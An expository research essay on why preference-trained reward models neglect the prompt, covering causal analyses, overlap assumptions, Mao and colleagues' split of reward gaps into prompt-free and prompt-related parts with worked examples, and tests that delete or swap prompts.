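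A reward model can also infer what the prompt probably was from the responses, which usually contain clues about it. Text that begins "Imagine you have two toy magnets" was probably meant for a child. A reward model could learn that text written for children tends to be rejected if it is full of jargon. It would then rank many pairs correctly without using the prompt, even when the correct ranking depends on it. It would make mistakes when the prompt differed from the one the responses suggest, but this seldom happens in test pairs drawn from the same source as the training data.

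### Two possible causes of one label

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, use a causal graph to describe the problem, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. X is the prompt, Y₁ and Y₂ are the two responses, and C is the preference label. The contextual signal S measures how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt than the other, so it depends on all three texts. The artifact A covers differences between the responses in features that don't depend on the prompt. An arrow runs from S to C, and the question is whether one also runs from A to C. The team assumes that S and A together capture everything in the texts that affects the label.

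Their Proposition 3.1 states that traditional reward model training cannot always tell the graph with the second arrow from the graph without it. The proof considers the extreme case in which S and A are perfectly correlated. Leaving out constants and noise, let the probability that Y₁ wins be σ(β_s S + β_a A), where β_s and β_a are the weights on the signal and the artifact. If A always equals 2S in the training data, then

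σ(3S) = σ(S + A).

The left side gives the artifact no weight and the right side gives it a weight of 1, but both predict the same probability for every training pair, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ when the correlation no longer holds. For a new pair with S = 1 and A = −2, the left side gives Y₁ a probability of 0.95 and the right side gives it 0.27.

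Perfect correlation is possible here only because each pair of responses appears under one prompt. The artifact A depends only on the two responses, so if the same pair appeared under a second prompt that changed S, A would stay the same and could no longer be an exact multiple of S.

The proposition is modest, since a single example is enough to prove "not always". Real correlations are imperfect, and with enough data a model could in principle separate the two causes. Liu, Xiong and colleagues give two practical reasons why this is hard in ordinary training. Both responses are always on topic for their prompt, so the training data never includes the same responses under a different prompt, which would expose an artifact. Developers also can't adjust for every artifact, because they can't observe them all. The team's remedy is to add responses from other prompts to the training data. Their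 experiments used a pairwise reward model, but the proposition is about what can be learned from the labels, so it applies to scalar models as well.

In a hypothetical dataset where the longer response wins 80% of the time, a model could reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, without using the prompt. Scoring the longer response 1.39 higher every time would lower the average loss from 0.693 to 0.500.

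We cannot tell from the 80% figure why the longer responses won. They may have been more detailed, as *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) suggests, or annotators may have favoured length for its own sake. If annotators did favour length, the arrow from A to C correctly describes how the labels were produced. Liu, Xiong and colleagues want a reward model to behave as if that arrow were absent. This is a decision about what the model should learn, and the labels alone may not support it. *Patterning in Practice* similarly describes a reward model relying on surface cues that predict the chosen response in its training data, so the loss does not penalise the model for using them.

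### Overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, ask what the data must contain for a reward model to predict preferences over new texts. They treat the prompt and the two responses like a treatment in a medical trial, and the label as the outcome. Three assumptions, taken from causal inference, are enough to give the observed labels a causal reading:

- Consistency means that the recorded label is the one this annotator would give to this prompt and these responses.
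- Unconfoundedness means that nothing unrecorded affects both which texts annotators see and which they prefer. It can fail when people write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions and also like more technical answers.
- Positivity means that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing. When this has to hold separately for each kind of user, the authors call it overlap.

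No dataset could contain every combination of texts, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace positivity with a weaker condition, which requires that every combination of the features that matter have some chance of appearing. In the magnetism example, the data would need both simple and technical answers to children and to physicists. If physicists got only technical answers, the labels would contain no evidence about how they judge simple ones. In practice, certain features tend to occur together. Work-related prompts usually get formal replies, and complete answers are rarely short.

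Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also explain why a reward model can't safely drop the features of the prompt. The type of task can change the gap between two responses' rewards, not just add a constant to both that cancels out. For example, a summary should ideally be more concise than a piece of creative writing.

To measure the effect of limited overlap, they used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness rating plus three quarters of the instruction-following rating, generated labels from it, and varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, while accuracy on out-of-distribution pairs, in which the correlation was negative, fell from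 64.5% to 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63. At the nearest setting, 0.6, the reward model scored 67.8% on pairs with the same correlation and 59.7% on out-of-distribution pairs, so a test that used only pairs like the training data would have missed most of the problem.

This experiment supports the general claim that correlated features are hard to separate. It is only indirect evidence about prompt neglect, because neither rating depends on the response alone. Whether a response follows instructions depends on the prompt.

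In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, which has one set of prompts that annotators judged for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They told their reward models which objective applied and tested them on mismatched cases, such as a prompt from the harmlessness set judged for helpfulness. When the training data contained no mismatches, all three designs they tried scored just under 55% on these cases, probably because the kind of prompt perfectly predicted the objective during training and the models treated it as a cause of the preference. Poor overlap can therefore lead a reward model either to ignore the prompt or to rely on it for the wrong reason.

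The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. A model may still learn the right causes from data that violate them, particularly if the data come from several sources with different correlations.

### Low-dependency data

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *DARM* that standard training is vulnerable to low-dependency data, which are preference pairs whose better response can be picked almost without reading the prompt, such as a fluent answer paired with a garbled one. According to them, these pairs encourage the reward model to ignore the prompt and make it less accurate. They add a term to the training objective that keeps the score sensitive to the prompt.

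A reward model could learn to ignore the prompt because some preference pairs can be ranked correctly from the responses alone. A model that ignores the prompt has a low loss on these pairs. As their share of the dataset rises, the pairs that require the prompt contribute less to the average loss. That share may be large. Pitis and colleagues (2024) observe in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that, in earlier datasets, what people prefer in a specific context correlates highly with what they prefer in general.

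A low-dependency pair is still a valid training example. Its label is correct, and a reward model should score garbled text lower. A sufficiently flexible model could learn this and still use the prompt on other pairs. The harm arises when features learned from low-dependency pairs carry over to pairs where they mislead. This risk is greater for length than for garbled text, so two datasets with the same share of low-dependency pairs could produce quite different amounts of neglect.

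Some evidence suggests that training exaggerates such features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language-model judges for several biases and compared the results with the training data of widely used reward models. The models preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time, and across all the biases they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The paper concludes that standard training magnifies subtle patterns in the data. It did not sort the pairs by how much they depend on the prompt, so it supports only part of the *DARM* account.

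### What else decides the outcome

A reward model that reads the prompt can reach the same low loss as one that ignores it, so the loss allows a model to neglect the prompt but does not force it to. What training produces also depends on the initial language model, the architecture and how training proceeds.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show how much these other factors can matter in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They compared two kinds of reward model trained from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. An explicit reward model is the scalar design described earlier, in which a linear layer produces the score. An implicit reward model has no such layer, and its score is β times the log-ratio used in DPO, so it comes directly from the probabilities of the response's tokens.

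The team worked out how one training step on a prompt x with responses y_w and y_l changes the score of some other response y′ to a prompt x′. Write h(x, y) for the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. If training changes only the linear layer, the score of an explicit model changes by

η · σ(−gap) · ⟨h(x′, y′), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)⟩,

where η is the learning rate and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The score of y′ rises if its representation is closer in direction to that of the chosen response than to that of the rejected one. For an implicit model, the change also depends on which exact tokens the responses share. A step that raises the score of the chosen response can even lower the score of a paraphrase of it.

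The experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and did not hold the representations fixed. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. A token-level shift rewords or translates responses, or uses a different test within the same subject. A domain shift moves to another subject, such as from general chat to mathematics and code.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
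|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models did better on new wording, while the implicit ones did better when models trained on UltraFeedback were tested on mathematics and code. A seemingly small design choice therefore changed what the reward models learned from the same data and loss, so the loss alone cannot fully explain prompt neglect.

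The study does not show that either kind of model reads the prompt. Its tests mostly reword the responses, or change the prompts and the responses together. None keeps the same two responses and changes the prompt so that the other response becomes correct. The most striking result comes from prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The team wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and always marked agreement as better. On paraphrases of these responses, the explicit models scored 100% and the implicit ones about 2%. But the explicit models could have scored 100% just by recognising agreement, without using the statement at all.

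Razin and colleagues do not apply their formula to this question, but it suggests how the starting model could matter. Suppose the language model represented every text as the sum of a prompt part and a response part, h(x, y) = a(x) + b(y). The prompt part would cancel in h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l), so with a linear layer on top, the reward gap between two responses would be the same for every prompt, whatever the training data contained. If the representation encoded whether an explanation suits its audience, a training step on the child prompt would not necessarily raise A above B for the physicist. Both cases are simplifications, because real training usually changes the representations too.

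Researchers disagree about what the starting model contributes. *GRAM* (2025) claims that standard pretraining and fine-tuning do not cover the correspondence between an input and a response, and adds a stage in which the model learns to write two responses to each input. The claim seems too strong, since a language model has to use the prompt to predict a sensible reply, although predicting a reply is a different task from judging one. Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, argues that misplaced attention to the context is partly due to the architecture, because each token in the decoder-only models that most developers use can draw information only from earlier tokens.

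Verhoeven and colleagues measured how far reward models memorised individual pairs during training. They trained the same reward model, built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on 25 subsets of each dataset. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. Their measure of memorisation was the difference between how well the models predicted a pair when they had trained on it and when they had not.

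Training on a pair helped most when the user strongly preferred one response, although the strength of the preference made little difference on pairs the models had not seen. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this as the models lowering the average loss by widening the gap on easy examples, even though memorising the hard ones would be better. In PRISM, the training objective included the strength of each preference, which may account for part of the effect, but the same pattern appeared in COMMUNITY, where the objective did not include preference strength.

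In PRISM, the strongest predictor of the reward model's performance was which language models had written the two responses. Performance fell when the same model had written both. The reward model never received the writers' names, so it must have picked up their style, which is a response-only feature. In COMMUNITY, the models instead memorised the preferences of a group of users recruited in a second wave, and Verhoeven and colleagues think that the users' prompts helped to identify them. These findings rest on regressions that explain between 33% and 63% of the variation in the measures, so they are stronger evidence of correlation than of causation.

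## Splitting a reward into prompt-free and prompt-related parts

A reward model can favour long answers in general and still respond to a request for brevity, so its score may combine a fixed bias with a real reading of the prompt. Mao and colleagues propose a way to separate the two in a trained scalar reward model, without training a second model. They write each score as a sum,

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y).

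The prompt-free reward r₂ stays the same whatever the prompt, and the prompt-related reward r₁ is everything that remains.

Only reward gaps reflect preferences, so they split the gap in the same way. For two responses y₁ and y₂, write Δ(x) for the gap r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Then

Δ(x) = Δ₁(x) + d,

where Δ₁(x) is the prompt-related gap and d is the prompt-free gap, a single number for the pair. In a slide presentation of the work, Mao and colleagues explain d as the preference the reward model would have if the prompt were unknown, and Δ₁ as the extra preference information that the prompt supplies.

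Suppose y₁ is the four-paragraph explanation of the blue sky and y₂ is the single sentence. A reward model scores y₁ higher than y₂ by 3 when the user asks for detail and by 1 when the user asks for one sentence. The prompt affects the scores, since the gap shrinks by 2, but y₁ scores higher both times. If the prompt-free gap d is 2, the prompt-related gaps are +1 and −1, so the prompt-related part ranks the responses correctly under both prompts. Any other value of d between 1 and 3 would give the same rankings, so the equation alone does not determine d.

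### Conditions from information theory

To determine d, Mao and colleagues use mutual information, a measure of how much one random quantity reveals about another. It is built from entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is. If A takes each value a with probability p(a), its entropy is H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), and

MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B),

where H(A, B) is the entropy of the two taken together. Two separate tosses of a fair coin have entropy log 2 each and 2 log 2 together, so their mutual information is zero. If B is instead a copy of A, the two together have entropy log 2 and the mutual information is log 2, or 0.693. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent.

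A reward gap becomes a random quantity once the logistic function turns it into the probability of choosing y₁. Mao and colleagues define four such random choices over the whole dataset:

| Choice | Probability of choosing y₁ | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| W | σ(Δ(x)) | The reward model's preference under the actual prompt |
| W_avg | The average of σ(Δ(x′)) over the prompts x′ that go with the pair | Its overall preference between the two responses |
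| Z_rel | σ(Δ₁(x)) | The preference of the prompt-related part |
| Z_free | σ(d) | The preference of the prompt-free part |

They then require that

MI(Z_free; W_avg) = MI(Z_free; W) and MI(Z_rel; W_avg) = 0.

The equation for Z_free means that the prompt-free part contains as much information about the overall preference as about the preference under the actual prompt, so learning which prompt was used makes no difference to this part. The equation for Z_rel means that the prompt-related part contains no information about the overall preference, so it includes no general preference for one response.

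A useless split also meets both requirements. Suppose d is a huge negative number for every pair and Δ₁ is a correspondingly huge positive number. The choice Z_rel is then y₁ practically every time, and Z_free practically never is. A choice that is always the same carries no information about anything else, so all the mutual information terms fall to zero. To exclude this case, Mao and colleagues look for the split that gives Z_rel the greatest entropy. A choice between two options has zero entropy when it is certain and the maximum, log 2, when both options are equally likely.

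Two theorems connect this problem to something a program can compute. Theorem 1 states that any r₂ that depends only on the response satisfies the equation for Z_free. The proof shows that each joint outcome has the same probability whether one averages over prompts before or after the random choice. Satisfying the equation does not prove that r₂ ignores the prompt. Mao and colleagues ensure that it does by making d the same for every prompt. Theorem 2 states that, if the scores are bounded, there is an optimal split in which the prompt-related part, averaged over prompts, is exactly even for each pair of responses.

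### The one-half rule

Theorem 2 leads to a simple rule. The prompt-free gap is the number d for which

the average over prompts of σ(Δ(x) − d) = ½.

The value d is the number of points we would have to subtract from y₁'s score for the two responses to have the same average score over the prompts.

Such a number exists because raising d lowers every term σ(Δ(x) − d), so the average falls steadily. Every term is above ½ when d is below all the gaps and below ½ when d is above them all, so the average equals ½ at exactly one value of d in between. At that value, Z_rel is equally likely to go either way for every pair, so knowing the pair doesn't help predict it. Since W_avg depends only on the pair, Z_rel and W_avg are independent. An even choice also has the maximum entropy, so the rule meets every requirement.

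The theorem does not show that this is the only optimal split. For two equally common pairs with the same overall preference, a split that makes Z_rel choose y₁ 60% of the time for one pair and 40% for the other also has entropy log 2 and gives no information about W_avg. Requiring an even result for each pair separately is therefore a sensible design choice that is stricter than the objective requires.

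In the sky example with two equally weighted prompts, the gaps are 3 and 1. Subtracting d = 2 leaves 1 and −1. Since σ(1) + σ(−1) = 0.731 + 0.269 = 1, the average is ½. With two equally weighted prompts, d is always the midpoint of the two gaps.

Three prompts with gaps of 4, 1 and 1 have a mean gap of 2, but d = 2 is too high:

[σ(2) + σ(−1) + σ(−1)] / 3 = (0.881 + 0.269 + 0.269) / 3 = 0.473.

The average reaches ½ at d ≈ 1.84, which leaves prompt-related gaps of 2.16, −0.84 and −0.84:

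[σ(2.16) + σ(−0.84) + σ(−0.84)] / 3 = (0.897 + 0.302 + 0.302) / 3 = 0.500.

They differ because the logistic function flattens out. Once a gap is well above d, widening it further barely changes its term, so the gap of 4 affects d less than it affects the mean. When the gaps are close together, the function is almost a straight line over their range and d is close to the mean, but d moves towards the median as the gaps spread out. For example, gaps of 40, 10 and 10 have a mean of 20 and a median of 10, and the rule gives d ≈ 11.1.

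The rule also differs from converting the average preference probability back into a reward gap. With gaps of 3 and 1 in favor of the long answer, the average probability of preferring it is 0.84, which corresponds to a gap of 1.67. The rule instead gives 2, because subtracting 2 from both gaps brings the average probability to 0.5.

### Why a plain average of rewards fails

A simpler definition would set r₂(y) to a response's average score over the prompts that go with it. This average also doesn't depend on any one prompt, but Mao and colleagues reject it because it can contradict the preferences it is supposed to represent.

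Their Appendix B gives an extreme case. On a set of prompts with a total probability of 0.001, y₁ scores 1,000,000 and y₂ scores 0. On all other prompts, y₁ scores 0 and y₂ scores 1. The average score is 1,000 for y₁ and 0.999 for y₂, so y₁ appears far better even though the reward model scores y₂ higher on 99.9% of prompts. The one-half rule gives d ≈ −1, in favour of y₂.

Real reward models seldom produce scores of a million, but smaller outliers have the same effect. If y₁ scores 20 higher on one prompt in ten and 1 lower on the other nine, it leads by 1.1 on average, but d is about −0.78.

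They trace the problem to the free term c(x) in the Bradley-Terry model, which can leave scores under different prompts without a common scale, whereas a probability of 0.7 means the same thing under every prompt. This is a reason not to average the two responses' scores separately, because if y₁ mostly occurs with high-scoring prompts, it gains an advantage unrelated to preference. Averaging the gaps between the two responses' scores over a shared set of prompts avoids this, since c(x) cancels within each gap. In the Appendix B example, both responses have the same prompt distribution, so the free term does not cause the misleading average. The one-half rule improves on a mean gap because no single prompt can dominate it, but the two are close when the gaps are ordinary, as in the 4, 1, 1 example.

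### Searching for d

No general formula gives d directly, so the algorithm finds it by binary search. If scores lie between −5 and 5, the gap must lie between −10 and 10. For the gaps of 3 and 1, the search proceeds as follows:

1. It tries the midpoint, 0. The average of σ(Δ(x) − 0) is 0.84, which is above ½, so d must be greater than 0.
2. It tries 5. The average is 0.07, so d must be less than 5.
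3. It tries 2.5, where the average is 0.40, and then 1.25, where the average is 0.64. So d lies between 1.25 and 2.5.

Each trial halves the interval, and after eleven trials it is less than 0.01 wide. The search takes almost no computation because the gaps do not change from one trial to the next. Most of the computation goes into running the reward model on both responses under every prompt in the sample.

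### Which prompts count

The average in the rule weights each prompt x by P(x | y₁, y₂), the probability that the prompt was x given that these two responses appeared together, regardless of which one annotators preferred. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to P(x) · P(y₁, y₂ | x), so a prompt gets more weight if it is common or likely to have produced the pair. Mao and colleagues sample prompts and weight each one by P(y₁, y₂ | x), which is called importance sampling.

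If the developers have the language model that wrote the responses, they can calculate this weight exactly. The model wrote the two responses independently, so

P(y₁, y₂ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x),

and each factor is the product of the probabilities that the language model gave to the response's tokens.

With exact weights, the original prompt may dominate the average. Suppose every token is 10% less likely under some other prompt than under the original. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the pair is 0.9²⁰⁰ times as likely under that prompt, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even 300,000 such prompts, all as common as the original, would together have only about 0.0002 of its weight. Unless the sample includes close variants of the original, d will almost equal the whole gap, and the method will classify nearly all of the gap for that pair as prompt-free.

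Nobody can calculate these probabilities for most public datasets, so Mao and colleagues assign the weights by hand. Their sample of K prompts always includes the original, which gets a fixed weight p, and each of the others gets (1 − p)/(K − 1). Setting p = 1 makes the entire gap prompt-free. They defend this as a pessimistic estimate because, when a pair comes with only one prompt, there is no other prompt with which to confirm that the preference depended on it.

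They do not report the values of p and K that they used, although the result can depend heavily on p. For example, a pair of responses might have a gap of 4 under its own prompt and 0 under every other one. A model that uses the prompt might well behave this way, since two explanations of why the sky is blue are about equally useless to someone who wants a pasta recipe. The prompt-free gap is 3.79 with p = 0.9, 2 with p = 0.5, and 0.21 with p = 0.1, so the same behaviour can look almost entirely prompt-free or almost entirely prompt-related depending on p. Comparing pairs under the same p avoids part of this problem. But as p approaches 1, ranking pairs by d becomes the same as ranking them by their total gap, and a small d then means only that the reward model hardly separates the two responses.

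Lower values of p have a different drawback. They give more influence to prompts unrelated to the responses. A scalar reward model returns a number for the sky explanations under the pasta prompt, but its training data did not teach it to score such mismatched pairs accurately. Mao and colleagues exclude the implicit rewards of DPO partly because the log-ratio of probabilities can be very unstable when the prompt and response do not match. They also exclude generative judges, whose verdicts can change with the order of the two responses. Scalar models always produce a usable score, but this is not evidence that the score for a mismatched pair is meaningful.

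The prompt-free gap depends on the mix of relevant prompts as well as on the reward model. Consider a reward model that always uses the prompt correctly, preferring the long answer by 2 when the user wants detail and the short one by 2 when the user wants brevity. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, d = 0, but if 80% of users want detail, d ≈ 1.52 in favour of the long answer. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this dependence when they describe r₂ as a joint product of the model and the data distribution.

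### What the additive form assumes

Any score can be written as a fixed number plus a remainder, but the split assumes that the fixed number describes something real, such as a constant bonus for length to which the prompt adds its own contribution. A prompt might instead make that bonus larger or smaller. Mao and colleagues name the additive form as the main limitation of their work and say that its inaccuracy prevents them from using the prompt-related reward directly as a score.

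To see how badly the method fails when the form is wrong, they built an artificial reward that multiplies its two parts:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) · (length of y / average length).

Here r₁ is 1.0 for the response that suits the prompt better, 0.1 for the one that suits it worse, and 0.5 for each if both suit it about equally, plus random noise. They applied this reward to the prompts and responses in SHP, a public preference dataset, and ran their additive method on the results.

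In an example without noise, let y₁ be twice the average length and y₂ half of it. Under a prompt that favours y₁, the scores are 2.0 and 0.05, a gap of 1.95. Under a prompt that favours y₂, they are 0.2 and 0.5, a gap of −0.3. With equal weights, d = 0.825. This value does not recover the true length factor, but its positive sign correctly indicates a bias towards the longer response.

On SHP, too, most pairs whose preferred response was the shorter one got smaller values of d. The method can thus help find pairs that go against a bias even when d is not an accurate measurement. But the test covers only one kind of departure from the additive form, and the researchers added the length bias themselves, so it is little more than a plausibility check.

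Another difficulty is that, with three or more responses, the one-half rule gives a prompt-free gap for each pair but not always a prompt-free reward for each response. Suppose that, under three equally weighted prompts, response A beats B by 4, 1 and 1, and B beats C by 1, 4 and 1. A then beats C by 5, 5 and 2. The rule gives prompt-free gaps of 1.84 for A over B, 1.84 for B over C and 4.16 for A over C. If each response had a fixed score r₂(y), the gap for A over C would be the sum of the other two, 3.68. In the proof of Theorem 2, d is solved for one pair at a time, with no check that the results are consistent across pairs. This matters little if developers only want to rank pairs. Averaging each pair's gaps over the same prompts would avoid the problem, giving 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 4 for A over C.

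### Whether the prompt-free part should be small

Mao and colleagues want the prompt-free gap to be small, and their training method favours pairs with a small gap. One reason they give is that the correct order of two responses can reverse under another prompt, so a reward model that relies mainly on the responses will get one of the two cases wrong. The other is that such a model is more likely to have learned spurious cues such as length and format. In their view, a large prompt-free gap often suggests that the model has overfitted to preferences unrelated to the prompt.

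But some quality is prompt-free. Suppose a good reward model scores a clear response 4 points higher than a garbled one under every ordinary prompt. The rule then gives a prompt-free gap of d = 4 and a prompt-related gap of zero, and shrinking d would make the reward model worse.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* describes *DIR*, which also uses mutual information but reduces only the information that the reward model's preference shares with a named attribute, such as length. It preserves what the preference shares with the prompt and the responses, so the reward model can still give a bonus for clear writing. However, developers have to know which attribute to name, whereas the prompt-free gap can reveal a bias that nobody has thought of.

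Mao and colleagues do not directly answer the objection, but their use of d makes it less damaging. They do not subtract d from the reward model's scores, so a model trained their way can still reward clear writing. They also claim only that a large gap "often" suggests overfitting. A reward model trained on fewer pairs of clear and garbled text may still learn to tell them apart, because the difference is easy to learn. Whether it does so in practice depends on the dataset and cannot be determined from a formula for d.

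In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give evidence that relevance to the prompt is a poor substitute for quality. They also assume an additive split, but they apply it to the numerical representation of the response, which they model as the sum of a part that comes from the user's intention and a part made up of artifacts independent of the prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt's representation from the response, and treat a small reconstruction error as a sign that the response addresses the prompt.

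On 300 preference pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety, the best version of this decoder distinguished preferred responses from stylistic rewrites of them 87.7% of the time, but did no better than chance at distinguishing preferred responses from rejected ones. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that their score adds something human labels lack. It also means that the worse response can still be closely tied to the prompt, as wrong answers to mathematics problems usually are. The decoder can make the opposite error by scoring a correct refusal of a harmful request as off topic, and the team switches the score off during training when the disagreement is too strong. Mao's prompt-related reward is broader than this measure of relevance because it can include whether an answer is correct for the question, so the result is evidence against only the simplest version of the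 idea that prompt-related means good.

A reasonable preference and a faulty one can produce the same d. Under every prompt, a reward model might score clear text 4 higher than garbled text and long answers 4 higher than short ones, so d would be 4 for both pairs. Only the preference for length is a fault, because some prompts call for short answers. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know the correct choice under more than one prompt, which they cannot learn from the reward model's own scores.

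## Tests that remove or replace the prompt

You can test whether a reward model uses the prompt by deleting or replacing the prompt and scoring the same responses again. If the reward gap between the responses barely changes, the prompt had little influence on it. It is harder to judge whether the prompt should have had more influence, because that depends on which response is better under the new prompt, and in most of these tests nobody has established that.

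### Random prompts

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, on response pairs from two of its training datasets. For each pair, they computed the reward gap under its own prompt and then under prompts drawn at random from the dataset. On average, a pair's gap under random prompts was about the same as its original gap. They conclude that the gap depends mainly on the responses.

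The test compares gaps, so the free term c(x) cancels and cannot distort the result. The prompt can still affect the preference even if the average gap is unchanged. If the gaps under random prompts average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the preference almost never reverses. If the standard deviation is 3 and the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, about 16% of random prompts reverse it. Mao and colleagues plot the spread but do not report how often the preference changed.

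Mao and colleagues call the new combinations of prompt and responses meaningful queries, but the correct reward gap for them is unclear. For the two sky explanations under the pasta prompt, it should perhaps be close to zero, although one could argue that the single sentence is better because it wastes less of the user's time. For other pairs, the original preference should stay the same. For example, a refusal is still better than instructions for making a bomb, even if the user asked about pasta. A dataset contains both kinds of pairs, so the correct average gap under random prompts probably lies between zero and the original value. Mao and colleagues use a hypothetical diagram, not a measured case, to illustrate how a swap could produce a wrong preference.

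There are two other reasons for caution. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that preference data does not fully determine what a reward model infers outside the data's coverage. Unrelated prompts usually fall outside that coverage. The pairs also came from the model's own training data. If the model had memorised some of them, it could reproduce their gaps under any prompt, and a swap on unseen pairs might show a larger effect of the prompt. The result is good evidence that the responses largely determine this model's gaps on familiar pairs, but it does not show how many of the model's preferences are wrong.

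### Deleting the start of the prompt

In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and tested it on the validation set while cutting more and more from the start of each prompt. The model picked the preferred response 72.0% of the time with the full prompt, 71.9% with half of the prompt removed, 68.5% with 90% removed and 61.8% with 97% removed. Guessing would give 50%, so the model kept 84% of its advantage over guessing with 90% of the prompt removed. Dou and colleagues conclude that it had learned a shortcut and often relied mainly on the response.

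The same figures show that the model used the end of the prompt. Removing the first 90% led to a drop of 3.5 points, and removing the next 7% led to a further drop of 6.6. In a prompt of 300 tokens, the last 10% is 30 tokens, which is enough for a question such as "Can you recommend a few laptops suitable for everyday office work?" The last 3% is nine tokens, which would cut that question short.

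Dou and colleagues took HH-RLHF prompts of more than 300 tokens, divided each into ten equal segments, and asked GPT-4o whether each segment was relevant to judging the responses. They checked its answers against a small set of labelled examples. The segments GPT-4o marked as relevant occurred throughout the prompts but were concentrated towards the end. A person who saw only the last tenth of each prompt might therefore also judge most of these pairs correctly.

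Dou and colleagues interpret this pattern differently, suggesting that a reward model trained on such data learns to neglect the earlier turns even when they matter. This is plausible, but the deletion test cannot confirm it, because accuracy would drop just as little if the earlier turns were unnecessary for most pairs. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need pairs in which the better response depends on something the user said early in the conversation.

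Overall accuracy can also hide changes in individual choices. If deleting half of the prompt turned 10% of choices from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy would not change. The share of pairs on which the reward model changed its preference would better measure the prompt's influence.

The 61.8% figure would be easier to interpret next to a baseline that doesn't use the prompt, such as a classifier trained only on the responses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can apply an individual user's standards, includes such a baseline for its own data. Its logistic-regression classifiers, which use only stylistic features of the responses, reach at most 65% accuracy, even when trained on the same subject area. In a second check, a language model rewrote every response with different vocabulary and syntax but the same meaning. The accuracy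 of six scalar reward models changed by no more than 2.1 percentage points.

The paper concludes that reward models do not depend on superficial template cues. Both results are evidence that the models do not succeed on this benchmark through wording alone. They are weaker evidence that the models use the prompt, because a paraphrase preserves the content of a response, and a reward model can judge much of that content without seeing the prompt.

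### Editing the conversation

Dou and colleagues also rewrote conversations by hand to make a response less suitable, then scored the same response again. In one case, a user planning to switch to a plant-based diet asks for tips, and the response recommends preparing meals in advance and trying new recipes. The reward model scored it 3.06. In the edited version, the user is switching for ethical and environmental reasons and ends by asking how else to reduce their environmental impact. The response now misses most of the question, but its score fell only to 2.91.

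In the other case, a user who needs a laptop for work and web browsing asks for models suited to everyday office work. The response, which lists three gaming laptops, scored 1.52. When the team changed the final question to "Can you recommend a few more laptops?", the score rose to 2.36. The team considers the increase unreasonable because the user had said earlier in the conversation what the laptop was for.

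Both cases compare raw scores across different prompts, but the Bradley-Terry loss only constrains score differences between responses to the same prompt. The small drop in the diet case could therefore hide a large fall relative to other responses. The team could have checked for this by scoring a second response, such as advice on reducing household waste, under both versions of the conversation. If the reward model preferred the meal-planning advice both times, that would be clear evidence of an error.

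If we take the scores at face value, the two cases suggest different faults. Changing the final question hardly moved the score in the diet conversation, but changing only the final question in the laptop conversation raised the score by 0.84. In the laptop conversation, the reward model therefore seems to have used the final question but neglected the earlier turn that explained the user's needs. This would fit the deletion results, but we cannot tell from two hand-picked conversations how common either fault is.

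### Attention shares

Dou and colleagues also examined attention inside the reward model, which is a type of neural network called a transformer. In each layer, every token gathers information from itself and earlier tokens through a weighted average. The weights, or attention shares, add up to one. The team measured the shares in the final token's average because the reward model computes its score from the representation of that token, which marks the end of the response.

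Most of the attention, between 60% and 89% depending on the layers, went to two other marker tokens, one at the beginning and one between the prompt and the response. The prompt received 5% to 22% and the response 6% to 20%. The prompt's share was at least as large as the response's in six of the seven groups of layers reported, so these figures do not show that the model favours the response, although Dou and colleagues describe the attention to the prompt as insufficient. In long conversations, the prompt may still receive less attention per token.

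Attention shares are weak evidence about what causes a score, partly because information from the prompt can reach the final token indirectly. The marker between the prompt and the response received 27% to 40% of the final token's attention. Because the marker comes after the entire prompt and before the response, its representation may summarise the prompt but cannot contain anything from the response. The response tokens have also drawn on the prompt in earlier layers. The final token could therefore depend heavily on the prompt while giving the prompt's own tokens only a small share of its attention.

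The attention share also doesn't measure the information being averaged. A large weight contributes almost nothing if the vector it multiplies is close to zero, and a small weight on a large vector may decide the score. A causal test would block the routes from the prompt to the final token, including indirect ones, and measure how much the reward gap changed.

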